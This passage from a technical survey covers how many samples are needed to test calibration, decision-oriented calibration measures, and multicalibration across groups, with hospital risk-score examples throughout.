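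The 1/ε³ rate is the best possible for the sample's distance. Qiao considers a calibrated score with k evenly spaced values between 1/3 and 2/3, each assigned to a single input, and a sample of k³ patients. For k = 100, that is a million patients, with about 10,000 at each value. Chance moves each observed death rate by about 0.005, while neighbouring scores are only 0.0033 apart. Moving each value to its observed death rate changes the scores by an average on the order of 1/k, and so does merging neighbouring values. The measured distance is therefore on the order of 1/k, although the true distance is 0.

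An estimate that is accurate in both directions needs a sample that grows with |X|. In Qiao's example, a quarter of the patients share one input with a score of 1/3, and another quarter share a second input with a score of 2/3. The true risk at both inputs is 1/2. The remaining half of the patients have a score of 1/2 and are spread evenly over the other inputs. In the "pure" case, their true risk is also 1/2, so the only calibrated predictor assigns 1/2 to everyone, and the distance to it is 1/12, or about 0.083.

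In the "mixed" case, a fair coin has fixed the outcome for each of the other inputs. A predictor can then lower the score to 1/3 for a quarter of these inputs, all with certain survival, and raise it to 2/3 for another quarter, all with certain death. Both scores are calibrated. These changes of 1/6 affect a quarter of all patients, so the distance is at most about 1/24, or 0.042.

The samples look the same until one of the many inputs repeats. With a million inputs, an estimate accurate to within 0.02 with probability 2/3 therefore requires at least about 1,600 patients. For smaller ε, Qiao adds a large group of correctly scored patients, so only a fraction of the sample is informative. The resulting bound is about √|X|/(50ε) for ε below 0.01 and a success probability of 99%. The table applies the results to a million possible inputs. The first and third rows omit constant factors.

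| Task | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to keep the sample's distance from exceeding the true distance by more than ε | 8 million | 1 billion |
| Minimum for estimating the distance to within ε by any method | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Enough for the sample's distance to be within ε in both directions | 40 billion | 1 trillion |

The minimum in the second row is smaller than the number in the first because it applies to every possible method, including ones nobody has found. For a million inputs at ε = 0.005, it is about the same as the earlier coin-flip bound, so the size of the domain adds little. But a record with 40 yes-or-no entries allows about a trillion inputs, which raises the minimum to about 4 million patients. The third row comes from learning the whole distribution, which takes on the order of |X|/ε² samples. It is unknown whether the true requirement grows like √|X|,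 like |X| or at a rate in between.

Qiao attributes the asymmetry to a lack of short proofs. A nearby calibrated predictor proves that the distance is small, and it remains nearly calibrated on a random sample. Proving that the distance is large requires ruling out every partition, and in general no short proof exists unless NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

An auditor can still use the sample's distance as an approximate lower bound and the binned ECE plus the bin width as an upper bound. But in both the pure and mixed cases, the lower bound is at most about 0.042 and the upper bound is at least 0.083, so the auditor cannot tell from these bounds which case holds.

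If the two thresholds are far enough apart, an auditor can distinguish them by estimating the smooth calibration error, which takes a number of samples that doesn't depend on |X|. For example, a distance of at most 0.0001 implies a smooth calibration error of at most 0.0002, while a distance of at least 0.1 implies one of at least 0.0003. Distinguishing these two cases takes on the order of 100 million samples.

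### Many classes

Even the lower distance becomes intractable to measure when there are many possible outcomes. A predictor for K classes returns a vector of K probabilities, and it is calibrated if, among the cases that receive a given vector, the classes occur with exactly those probabilities. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) extends the lower distance to this setting by adding up the changes in all K probabilities. It proves that distinguishing a distance of 0 from one of at least α takes at least (c/α)^((K−1)/2) samples, where c is an unspecified constant. If c/α were 4, each additional class would double this number, from about 500,000 for 20 classes to about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100.

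The proof again compares a world with random outcomes to one with a fixed table, which now assigns one class to each prediction vector. With two classes, such a table hardly raises the lower distance, because predictions with opposite errors lie close together and a small change can merge them. Only about 1/α predictions fit between 0 and 1 at a spacing of α, but the number that fit in K − 1 dimensions is exponential in K. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum choose a set of vectors that are all far from each other and from any prediction that gives one class probability 1.

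Because the vectors are far apart, no small change can calibrate the predictions in the fixed-table world. The auditor needs to see a repeated vector to tell the worlds apart, which takes a sample on the order of the square root of the number of vectors.

Checking each class separately is much easier, but it misses errors in sums of class probabilities. Suppose a hospital predicts the probabilities of death in hospital, death after discharge, and two kinds of recovery. Each of the four probabilities can be calibrated on its own even if 30% of the patients whose two predicted risks of death add up to 20% die.

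Projected smooth calibration, which Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum introduce, covers all such sums. Let vᵢ be the predicted probability of class i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that class occurs and 0 otherwise. The error is the maximum of

E[ Σᵢ wᵢ(v)(yᵢ − vᵢ) ], with wᵢ(v) = φᵢ(aᵢ · v).

Each aᵢ is a vector with entries between −1 and 1, and each φᵢ is a weight function of the kind used to define the smooth calibration error. If aᵢ has a 1 for every class in some set and 0 elsewhere, then aᵢ · v is the predicted probability of that set. So if the error is small, the predicted probability of every set of classes has a small smooth calibration error.

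An auditor can check whether this error is at most α using K^O(1/α) samples and similar running time, both polynomial in K for fixed α. Each weight depends on v only through the single number aᵢ · v, so the weights cannot fit an arbitrary table over exponentially many vectors. A polynomial of degree O(1/α) approximates any permitted φ to within α. Applying this polynomial to aᵢ · v gives a weighted sum of products, each containing at most O(1/α) predicted probabilities. The auditor therefore only needs to look for correlations between the residuals and about K^O(1/α) such products, and can use a kernel to do this without listing them.

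For 20 classes and α = 0.1, K^(1/α) is about 10¹³, so it improves on exponential growth only when there are many classes. For sets of at most m classes, the number of samples falls to m^O(1/α), which does not depend on K.

The gradual weights matter for the running time. If the weights could jump at a threshold, the auditor could check, for example, all patients whose total predicted risk of death is above 20%. A polynomial number of samples would still be enough, but Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum prove that no polynomial-time algorithm could do the audit, assuming that certain random logic formulas are hard to refute.

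## Does a passed calibration test protect someone who acts on the predictions?

A hospital whose doctors use a risk score to decide whom to treat may care less about how miscalibrated the score is than about how much the miscalibration worsens their decisions. Rossellini and colleagues want a measure of calibration error to be testable, meaning that a finite sample can verify that it is small, and actionable, meaning that a small value limits the loss of someone who acts on the predictions. The ECE is actionable but not testable on every distribution. The smooth calibration error is testable, but it gives a much weaker limit on the loss.

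### The cost of acting on a wrong score

Suppose treating a patient who would have survived anyway carries a loss of 0.35, and not treating a patient who then dies carries a loss of 0.65. For a patient with true risk q, the average loss is 0.35(1 − q) with treatment and 0.65q without it. The loss without treatment is larger by q − 0.35, so treatment is better when q is above 0.35. The doctor does not know q and compares the score with 0.35 instead.

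In the hospital example from the first section, 30% of patients have a score of 0.3 but a true death rate of 0.4. The doctor leaves them untreated, which results in a loss 0.05 higher per patient than treating them, or 0.015 higher averaged over all patients. The other error adds no loss, because the score of 0.7 and the true rate of 0.6 are both above the treatment threshold.

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, measure such losses by swap regret, the most that someone could have gained by replacing each action with another everywhere they took it. If the doctor's only actions are "treat" and "don't treat", the swap regret in this example is zero. Replacing "don't treat" with "treat" would gain nothing, because it would also treat the 60% with a risk of 0.1, and the untreated patients as a whole have a death rate of only 0.2.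 But if the doctor has a separate care plan for each score, a swap can change the plan for just the patients with a score of 0.3, and the regret is 0.015.

The calibration decision loss is the largest swap regret over all decision problems with utilities between 0 and 1, for someone who takes the predictions at face value. Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu introduced it in 2024. They proved that, to within a factor of 2, it equals the loss at the worst threshold μ,

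max over μ of E[ (q − μ)₊ · 1(v ≤ μ) + (μ − q)₊ · 1(v > μ) ],

where q is the true rate at score v, x₊ is the larger of x and 0, and 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the hospital the worst threshold is 0.3, where the formula gives 0.03, so the decision loss is between 0.03 and 0.06.

Hu and Wu also showed that the decision loss is at least ECE² and at most twice the ECE. It can be close to the lower limit because an error matters only if it puts a patient on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.95 and are always 0.05 too low. The ECE is 0.05, but at any one threshold only about 5% of patients get the wrong decision, and each of them loses 0.025 on average. Averaged over all patients, the loss at that threshold is about 0.0013.

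The decision loss compares the doctor only with people who see the same score, so it is zero when every patient's score is the overall death rate.

### Why no measure meets both demands in full

The two worlds that make the ECE untestable also make the decision loss untestable. Outcomes are random in world A and come from a fixed table in world B. Suppose a doctor treats patients who score above 1/2, and each kind of mistake adds a loss of 1/2. The doctor's loss is about 0.21 per patient in both worlds. No rule based on the score does better in world A, but in world B someone who knew the table would have no loss.

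A measure that is zero for calibrated scores and never smaller than the avoidable loss must therefore be 0 in world A and at least about 0.21 in world B. Yet samples from the two worlds look the same when the score takes enough values. Bairaktari and colleagues prove a version of this result for measures that an auditor computes directly on the sample. One can avoid the problem by comparing the doctor with a smaller set of alternative rules or by changing how the doctor uses the score.

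### What a small smooth calibration error leaves open

Even a tiny smooth calibration error does not protect a doctor who applies a threshold to the raw score. In an example from Rossellini and colleagues, three quarters of patients will die. The score is 0.75 − ε for those who will die and 0.75 + ε for those who will survive, so moving every score by ε to 0.75 would make the scores calibrated. At a threshold of 0.75, the doctor treats exactly the wrong patients and loses 3/8 per patient, however small ε is, while the opposite rule would lose nothing.

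The doctor can limit this loss by rounding the score first. Suppose the doctor rounds each score at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged, and then applies the threshold. Scores of 0.7499 and 0.7501 now lead to nearly the same decisions. The ECE of the rounded score is at most

2m · smCE + 1/(2m).

The first term comes from a weight function that is +1 or −1 at each multiple of 1/m and linear in between, so its slope is at most 2m. The second is the largest average shift that the rounding can cause. Setting m to about 1/(2√smCE) makes the sum about 2√smCE, and the avoidable loss at any threshold is no larger than this sum. For a smooth calibration error of 0.01, m is 5 and the bound is 0.2.

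No other way of using the score improves on the square root by more than a constant factor. Bairaktari and colleagues show this by simplifying an argument of Hartline, Wu and Yang. Consider two hospitals that each have a smooth error of 0.01:

- In the first, half the patients have a score of 0.4 and half have 0.6, but the true risk is 0.5 for everyone.
- In the second, every patient has a score of 0.4 and a true risk of 0.39.

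With a treatment threshold of 0.45, doctors should treat everyone in the first hospital and nobody in the second. A rule that leaves patients with a score of 0.4 untreated loses 0.025 per patient in the first hospital, and a rule that treats them loses 0.06 per patient in the second. Randomizing between the two rules still loses at least about 0.018 per patient in one of the hospitals. If we move the scores to 0.49 and 0.51, the second hospital's risk to 0.4899 and the threshold to 0.495, the smooth error falls a hundredfold, to 0.0001, but this minimum loss falls only about tenfold, to about 0.0017.

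A sample of n patients determines the smooth error to within about 1/√n. The bound on decision loss scales with the square root of that error, so the sample can certify a loss only down to the order of n^(−1/4), or 0.1 for 10,000 patients.

### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues keep the plain threshold rule and reduce the set of alternatives. Their cutoff calibration error is

cutoff(D) = max over intervals I of | E[ (y − v) · 1(v ∈ I) ] |.

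For the hospital, the worst interval contains only the score 0.3, so the measure is 0.03. This measure bounds how much a doctor could gain by applying a monotone function to the score before applying the threshold.

To see why, suppose an increasing function lowers the effective threshold from τ to s. Treatment changes only for patients with scores between s and τ, and treating them gains E[(y − τ) · 1(s ≤ v < τ)]. Their scores are below τ, so the gain is at most E[(y − v) · 1(s ≤ v < τ)], which is no larger than the cutoff error. The same argument works if the threshold rises. A decreasing function can change the decisions on two intervals, so in general the gain is at most twice the cutoff error.

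Cutoff error is testable on any distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cutoff error of a sample is within (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n of the true value. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this bound requires about 200,000 patients, but its constant is loose. For a calibrated score, Kolmogorov's inequality for the largest running total of the residuals shows that the sample's cutoff error is at most √3/√n with probability at least 2/3, which is 0.017 for 10,000 patients.

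The cutoff error can be small even when every score is wrong, if the errors alternate in sign. Suppose a thousand equally common scores between 0.3 and 0.7 are alternately 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low. The cutoff error is only 0.0001, because neighbouring errors cancel. But if patients are treated when their score is above 0.5, a quarter of them have a true risk on the other side of that threshold from their score, by 0.05 on average. The average loss is therefore 0.0125 per patient. Avoiding it would require treating some patients while leaving others with higher scores untreated. Rossellini and colleagues consider it unrealistic to judge predictions against such rules, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

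Bairaktari and colleagues object that monotone alternatives cover only some kinds of miscalibration. Their objection applies when the score ranks patients in the wrong order over part of its range. Their own examples, over- and underconfidence, are not convincing, because moving overconfident scores towards 1/2 is a monotone change and the cutoff error detects such errors.

When there are few actions, a small cutoff error also limits the gain from changes that aren't monotone. Someone who takes the predictions at face value uses each action on one interval of scores. Swapping one action for another wherever it is used, even for every action at once, therefore gains at most a constant times the number of actions times the cutoff error. Bairaktari and colleagues credit this result to Roth and Shi.

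### Which sets of alternatives are testable

In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) work out how many samples each set of alternatives requires. A post-processing is a function κ that replaces the score v with κ(v). For a family K of post-processings, the decision loss relative to K is the largest reduction in loss that any member of K could achieve in any bounded decision problem. They assume that K contains the function that leaves the score unchanged, and that shifting the input or output of any member gives another member.

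Every such problem is approximately a mixture of threshold decisions, so κ matters only through the set of scores it moves above a threshold. Let d be the VC dimension of these sets. Estimating the decision loss relative to K to within ε takes at most on the order of d · log(1/ε)/ε² samples. At least on the order of √d samples are necessary, even for a test that is only required to accept perfectly calibrated scores and reject those with a decision loss above 1/8.

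The proof of the lower bound again compares random outcomes with a fixed table, now on about d/2 scores that the threshold sets can split in every possible way. For any table, some κ in K selects exactly the patients who will die, so the decision loss is usually at least 1/8. The auditor cannot distinguish the table from random outcomes until a score repeats.

If d is a million, the lower bound is about a thousand samples and the upper bound is about a million, ignoring constants and the dependence on ε. The number a plain test needs can be close to the lower bound. For example, suppose the score takes t equally common values and K contains every function. The sets can then split all t values, but the earlier test based on pairs of patients needs only about √t samples for a fixed error.

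No finite sample is enough to test the measure over Lipschitz post-processings, which change no faster than the score, even though weights of this kind make the smooth calibration error testable. Suppose the scores are spaced 0.0002 apart and κ is either 0.5001 or 0.4999 at each one. Straight lines between these points have a slope of at most 1, so every such κ is in the family. With a suitable κ, a threshold of 0.5 can select any subset of the 5,000 or so scores, and a finer spacing gives even larger sets. The two measures differ because a tiny change in the post-processed score can reverse a decision, while a tiny weight has only a tiny effect on the smooth error. Gopalan and colleagues show that the measure becomes testable if the loss must also change gradually with the prediction.

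For increasing functions, the threshold sets are the scores above some cutoff, and their VC dimension d is 1. A larger feasible family consists of functions whose threshold sets are unions of at most r intervals. These sets have VC dimension 2r, like the age bands in the first section, and estimating the decision loss takes on the order of r · log(1/ε)/ε² samples. The umbrella rule belongs to this family with r = 1, so an auditor can test against it with little extra data. There is also an efficient algorithm for the test.

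Up to constant factors, the decision loss relative to increasing functions lies between the squared cutoff error and the cutoff error. The score that is always 0.05 too low has a cutoff error of 0.05, but its loss at any threshold is only about 0.0013. A hospital that cares only about decisions might therefore reject a nearly harmless score if it tests the cutoff error.

### Rounding before acting

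Bairaktari and colleagues keep all swaps and ask the doctor to round the score instead. The binned ECE already offers a guarantee of this kind. If the doctor rounds every score down to a multiple of 1/m, the swap regret is at most twice the ECE of the rounded scores. When the score is calibrated, the ECE measured on a sample of n patients is off by about 1/m from rounding and √(m/n) from chance. The best choice of m is about n^(1/3), which leaves an error on the order of n^(−1/3), or 0.046 for 10,000 patients.

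The soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL) improves on this rate because noise in most bins cannot affect a threshold decision. With m bins, chance moves each observed death rate by about √(m/n). For a calibrated score, only bins within about that distance of the threshold can appear to be on the wrong side. They make up a fraction √(m/n) of all bins, so the total error is about m/n. With m = √n, both this error and the rounding error are about 1/√n.

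The SCDL uses the random rounding described above. Let πⱼ be the fraction of patients whose rounded score is j/m, and let qⱼ be their death rate. For each m, the measure finds the worst position i in

SCDLₘ = maxᵢ [ Σ_{j≤i} πⱼ (qⱼ − (i+1)/m)₊ + Σ_{j>i} πⱼ (i/m − qⱼ)₊ ].

This is the earlier threshold formula, except that it ignores small errors that could have come from the rounding. The SCDL is the smallest value of max(SCDLₘ, 1/m) over m = 2, 4, 8 and so on. Large errors therefore lead to coarse bins, which reduces noise.

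For the three-score hospital, the minimum occurs at m = 64 and the SCDL is about 0.022. If the doctor randomly rounds scores to multiples of 1/64 before acting, the theorem limits the swap regret in any decision problem with utilities between 0 and 1 to 2 · SCDL + 2/m, or about 0.074. In general the limit is at most four times the SCDL. This rounding turns a score of 0.3 into 0.297 four times out of five and into 0.313 otherwise, so with a threshold of 0.3, two patients with the same record could get different treatment. Always rounding down avoids this and keeps the guarantee, but the resulting measure can jump when scores change slightly.

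On any distribution, the SCDL of a sample of size n differs from the true value on average by at most the order of (log n)^1.5/√n. For calibrated scores the bound improves to (log n)/√n, and no measure with this kind of guarantee can do better than 1/√n. The logarithm makes a practical difference. If all constants were 1, the bound for calibrated scores would be 0.092 for 10,000 patients, twice the rate for the binned ECE, and it would fall below the binned ECE's rate only at about 24 million patients.

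Bairaktari and colleagues also ran simulations with logistic regressions and 1,000 cases. In a moderately misspecified setting, the SCDL averaged 0.036 (standard deviation 0.006) and the binned ECE averaged 0.117 (standard deviation 0.015). The SCDL therefore varied less in absolute terms but more relative to its mean. When they replaced each prediction f with 1 − f, the cutoff error no longer tracked the swap regret at a fixed threshold, while the SCDL still tracked it moderately well.

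### Comparing neighbours in the ranking

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, propose a measure with no bins at all. They sort the patients by score, multiply the residuals of each pair of neighbours and add up the products:

rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ rᵢ₊₁.

Neighbours have almost the same score, so if the true rate changes little between them, each product averages about the squared gap between rate and score. The true rankECE is the expected value of this sum for samples of size n. It is never above the mean squared gap and is at most (V + 1)/n below it, where V is the total up-and-down movement of the error curve. In world B, V is far too large for this bound to be useful, and the products average almost zero even though the mean squared gap is about 0.24.

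Estimating the rankECE requires no such assumption. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample value is within √(81 ln(2/δ)/(32n)) of the true value. For 10,000 patients and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.031. The rankECE is a squared error, so a constant gap of 0.05 contributes only 0.0025, well below the margin. A test based on the normal approximation is sharper, because the standard deviation for a calibrated score is at most about 0.25/√n, or 0.0025 for 10,000 patients. It still requires on the order of α^(−4) patients to detect a gap of α, compared with α^(−2.5) for T-Cal on Lipschitz errors. The rankECE uses only about n pairs, while T-Cal uses every pair within a bin.

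The decision guarantee covers post-processings that consist of at most M monotone pieces. For a doctor with a fixed threshold, none of them could reduce the loss by more than

√(rankECE + 8(M + 1)/n).

Such a function changes the doctor's decisions in the same direction within each of at most 2(M + 1) intervals. The proof treats these intervals as bins and shows that the rankECE is at least the squared binned error minus a small correction. Bounding the loss therefore involves taking a square root, so with the proved margin and M = 1, a measured rankECE of zero on 10,000 patients guarantees only that the loss is below about 0.18.

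### The measures compared

The last column of the table gives the smallest decision loss that data from 10,000 patients could certify if all constants were 1 and there were no logarithmic factors.

| Measure | How the doctor uses the score | Alternatives covered | Limit on the loss | Sampling error | Loss at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | directly | all | 2 × ECE | no general bound | none |
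| Calibration decision loss | directly | all | the measure itself | no general bound | none |
| Smooth calibration error | after rounding | all | order of its square root | n^(−1/2) | 0.1 |
| Binned ECE, n^(1/3) bins | after rounding | all | the ECE of the rounded score, doubled | n^(−1/3) | 0.046 |
| Cutoff calibration error | directly | monotone | 2 × cutoff error | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 |
| Decision loss relative to r intervals | directly | threshold sets of up to r intervals | the measure itself | √(r/n), up to logarithms | 0.01 × √r |
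| SCDL | after rounding | all | 4 × SCDL | n^(−1/2), up to logarithms | 0.01 |
| rankECE | directly | M monotone pieces | √(rankECE + 8(M + 1)/n) | n^(−1/2) | 0.1 |

A hospital that trusts its score to rank patients correctly has little reason to round it, because the cutoff error already covers any change of threshold. If the ranking may be wrong, the decision loss relative to a few intervals covers the simplest failures without changing how doctors use the score. The SCDL covers the other failures, but only for doctors who round the score before they decide.

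## How many samples does it take to check calibration on every group in a family?

With 1,000 groups and a score that takes 20 values, an auditor has 20,000 combinations of group and score to check, and the score could differ from the true outcome rate in any of them. The number of patients needed depends less on the number of groups than on how the definition of calibration error combines these 20,000 differences.

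### Three definitions of the error

Let g(x) be 1 if patient x belongs to the group g and 0 otherwise, and call the members of g who share a score v a cell. For each cell, let

b(g, v) = E[ g(x) · 1(f(x) = v) · (y − v) ].

This is the gap between the true rate and the score in the cell, multiplied by the cell's share of all patients. Three definitions of multicalibration error are in use:

- The worst gap is the largest value of |b(g, v)| divided by the cell's share, over all groups and scores. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this definition but exempt the smallest cells.
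- The summed error is max over g of Σᵥ |b(g, v)|. Collina, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, describe it as the largest group-weighted ECE.
- The swap error is Σᵥ max over g of |b(g, v)|, so the worst group may change from one score to the next.

The worst gap, the summed error and the swap error can be very different. Suppose a hospital has 20 wards of equal size and gives every patient in a ward the same score. Each ward has a different score, between 0.25 and 0.75. Half of the patients in each ward smoke. The smokers' true risk is 0.25 above the score and the others' is 0.25 below it, so the score is calibrated overall. The family consists of 20 groups, each made up of the smokers in one ward. The worst gap is 0.25. Each group makes up 1/40 of all patients and has only one score, so the summed error is 0.25/40, or about 0.006. The swap error adds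 up the errors of all 20 groups and is 0.125.

This example is adapted from *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026), which uses it to show that the swap error can be m times the summed error for a score with m values. The swap error is never larger than that, and never smaller than the summed error. The difference depends on which groups the family leaves out. If the hospital added the group of all smokers, the summed error would also be 0.125.

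Rounding the score also limits the difference. If the hospital divides the score range into K equal intervals and rounds each score to the midpoint of its interval, the swap error of the rounded score is at most 1/(2K) plus K times the original summed error. For a summed error of 0.0025 and 14 intervals, this bound is about 0.07.

### Why the worst gap requires a minimum group size

The worst gap counts every cell equally, however few patients it contains, so no finite sample can test it if the family may include arbitrarily small groups. For any sample size n, suppose a group makes up 1/(10n) of all patients. In one world, the score is right for everyone. In the other, it is right for everyone outside the group, but all members of the group die, even if their scores are close to 0. With probability at least 0.9, the sample contains no one from the group, so any test that reliably accepts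 the first world also accepts the second more than half the time.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every group contains at least a fraction γ of the population. Within each group, they divide the scores into intervals of width λ and ignore any interval that contains less than a fraction αλ of the group. There are at most 1/λ intervals, so the ignored ones together contain at most a fraction α of the group.

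Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that if |b(g, v)| were not divided by the cell's share, a predictor could evade the requirement by using many different scores, each for very few people. Even the largest |b(g, v)| would then look negligible. Summing the errors also prevents this, because the small errors add up.

Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, consider only groups that contain at least a fraction γ of the population and cells that contain at least a fraction ψ of their group. They prove that estimating the calibration gap in every such cell to within ε takes at least on the order of 1/(γψε²) samples. Their proof applies the coin-flip argument from the first section to a single cell that contains only a fraction γψ of the population.

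Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of all patients and its members are spread evenly over 20 scores. Each of its cells then contains one patient in 20,000. The two-point bound requires at least 45 patients from a cell to detect a gap of 0.05 there, which means about 900,000 patients overall.

Estimating all 20,000 gaps at once takes more patients. By Hoeffding's inequality, the death rate among N patients in a cell is off by more than 0.05 with probability at most 2 exp(−0.005N). By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. To keep this sum below 1/3, the auditor needs about 2,340 patients in every cell. If the smallest groups make up 0.1% of the population, that requires about 47 million patients, plus a small margin because cell counts vary. With α = λ = 0.05, the original definition exempts only cells with less than 0.25% of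 their group, which would raise the total to about 940 million.

### One group and one sign per score

The summed error requires no minimum group size. For any one group, it is a sum of absolute values, which equals the largest signed sum:

Σᵥ |b(g, v)| = max over σ of Σᵥ σᵥ b(g, v),

where σ assigns +1 or −1 to each score. If we fix the group and the signs, the sum on the right is the population average of g(x) · σ_f(x) · (y − f(x)), where σ_f(x) is the sign assigned to the patient's score. The auditor can estimate this like any other average. The summed error is the maximum of |G| · 2ᵐ such averages, where |G| is the number of groups. For 1,000 groups and 20 scores, there are about a billion.

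Each patient's term is between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality a given sample average exceeds its true value by more than ε with probability at most exp(−nε²/2). Reversing all the signs turns an underestimate into an overestimate, so the same bound covers errors in both directions. By the union bound, the probability that any of the averages is off by more than ε is at most

|G| · 2ᵐ · exp(−nε²/2).

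If none of them is, the largest sample average is within ε of the largest true average. Setting the failure probability to δ gives

n = 2(m ln 2 + ln|G| + ln(1/δ))/ε².

With m = 20, |G| = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and a success probability of 2/3, this is about 17,500 patients. In the bracket, the signs contribute 13.9, the groups 6.9 and the failure probability 1.1. A single group would take about 12,000 patients, and a million groups would take only about 23,000. The number of scores matters more here because the number of averages grows exponentially with it.

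When the auditor can list the groups, the audit only has to compute 20,000 observed gaps and add up 20 absolute values for each group. It doesn't have to try a billion combinations, because the best sign at each score is the sign of the observed gap. The audit also identifies which groups are miscalibrated, since any group whose measured error exceeds ε has a nonzero true error, except with probability at most δ. When the family is too large to list, finding the worst group can be computationally hard.

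The bound also extends to infinite families, because only the ways the family can split the n sampled patients matter. A family of VC dimension d can split them in at most about (en/d)ᵈ ways. For example, there are infinitely many age bands, but they can split 20,000 patients of different ages in only about 200 million ways. Replacing ln|G| with the logarithm of the number of splits, and using a standard argument that compares the sample with a second one, gives a sample size on the order of (m + d)/ε², up to a logarithmic factor on d. Okoroafor proves this bound for any fixed predictor with m values.

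A continuous score has no finite m. If the whole population is one of the groups, the score's summed error is at least its ECE and is untestable for the same reason as the ECE. Rounding the score to steps of about ε gives m ≈ 1/ε values, and the bound becomes 1/ε³ + d/ε².

### Small groups in the summed error

The summed error gives small groups little weight. A group with 0.1% of all patients can contribute at most 0.001, even if the score is wrong by 1 for every member. An audit with ε = 0.05 therefore provides no information about calibration on that group.

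To keep the ECE inside the group below 0.05, the auditor could set ε to 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005. The formula then gives a sample size of 17.5 billion patients. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the same scaling for estimates of population averages. These must be accurate to within αγ to be accurate to within α inside the group, so answering a list of queries fixed in advance takes on the order of log|G|/(αγ)² samples.

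This is far too pessimistic, because the average for a small group also has little noise. The term g(x) · σ_f(x) · (y − f(x)) is zero for the 99.9% of patients outside the group. The auditor can instead apply the calculation separately to the sampled members of each group. About 17,500 members of every group are enough, or 17.5 million patients in total if the smallest group makes up 0.1%. The total grows like 1/γ instead of 1/γ².

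An auditor who cares about small groups should therefore report errors within each group, along with the smallest group size that the sample can support. Sampling more patients from the small groups also helps, because the accuracy of each group's estimate depends on how many of its members are in the sample.

### A different group for each score

For the swap error, the auditor chooses a group as well as a sign for each score. There are (2|G|)ᵐ combinations, or about 10⁶⁶ in the example. Each one still gives an average of terms between −1 and 1, so the same argument leads to

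n = 2(m ln(2|G|) + ln(1/δ))/ε².

This is about 122,500 patients, seven times as many as for the summed error. The logarithm of the number of groups is now multiplied by m, because the auditor has 20 separate chances to pick the group with the most misleading noise.

Suppose a calibrated score takes 20 equally common values, all close to 1/2, and each of the 1,000 groups is a random half of the patients. With 17,500 patients, chance alone would produce a summed error of about 0.014 and a swap error of about 0.034. The swap error is larger because it takes the worst of the 1,000 groups separately at each value before adding up the errors, while the summed error uses the same group at all 20 values.

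Estimating the swap error for a family of VC dimension d takes on the order of md/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. Okoroafor proves this too, and shows that the groups the audit picks at each score are nearly the worst ones, in that their true errors add up to within 2ε of the swap error. With m ≈ 1/ε, the bound is d/ε³, compared with 1/ε³ + d/ε² for the summed error.

### How far the sample size could fall

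Okoroafor also proves that auditing takes at least on the order of √d/ε² samples for the summed error and √(md)/ε² for the swap error. The proof adapts the earlier example of random errors at t values, but the coin tosses now determine the errors for different kinds of patient instead of different scores.

J scores lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and d equally common kinds of patient receive each score. In the calibrated world, every kind of patient with score c has a death rate of c. In the miscalibrated world, the kinds that share a score form d/2 pairs, and a fair coin toss for each pair decides which kind has a death rate of c + β and which has c − β. The errors cancel within each pair, so the score is still calibrated for the whole population. For any one score and any subset of its d kinds, the family includes a group that contains the kinds in that subset and none of the score's other kinds.

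Okoroafor gives members of a group the weight +1 and everyone else −1, instead of 1 and 0. This changes the errors by at most a factor of 3 if the family includes the whole population, and the upper bounds above hold for either choice. With these weights, for any one score, the right group detects an error of β/J. A group that matches the coin tosses at one score does not separate the kinds at the others, so its error summed over all scores is β/J. The swap error uses a different group for each score, so it is β.

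Averaging the likelihood ratio over all coin tosses, as in the earlier proof, gives

total variation distance ≤ ½ √(exp(256 n²β⁴/(9Jd)) − 1).

If n is at most 0.1 √(Jd)/β², the distance is below 0.3, but a tester needs a distance of at least 1/3. Setting J = m and β = ε gives the bound for the swap error. For the summed error, J must be 1, because otherwise the error would be only β/J.

Both errors are exactly zero in the calibrated world, so the lower bounds hold even for a plain tester, which only has to distinguish an error of zero from one of at least ε.

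Okoroafor states the bounds for ε up to 1/1200 and at most 1/(1200ε) scores, which excludes the example with 20 scores and ε = 0.05. These limits come from using the same construction for a result on learning, where the scores must be far apart. When the score is fixed, the calculation requires only that the J scores be distinct and lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and that β be at most 1/4, so it also applies to the example.

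It also fits within a family of 1,000 groups. With ten kinds of patient at each score, there are five coin tosses, which have 32 possible results. One group for each result at each of the 20 scores makes 640 groups, and the lower bound for the swap error is then about 570 patients. For the summed error, a single score with 18 kinds of patient and 512 groups gives a lower bound of about 170 patients.

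Hu and colleagues' bound for predictors with few values is stronger in this case. If the family includes the whole population, the summed error is at least the ECE, and testing the ECE of a score with m values takes at least about 0.18 √m/ε² patients, or about 320 here. The number of patients needed to test the summed error must therefore grow with m as well as with d.

| Error | Enough, up to constants and logarithms | Example | Necessary, up to constants | Example |
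|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | (m + d)/ε² | 17,500 | (√m + √d)/ε² | 320 |
| Swap | md/ε² | 122,500 | √(md)/ε² | 570 |

The examples use m = 20, 1,000 groups, ε = 0.05 and a success probability of 2/3. Some of the difference between the columns comes from loose constants, but the rates also differ by a square root. Gopalan and colleagues left the same kind of gap for the decision loss.

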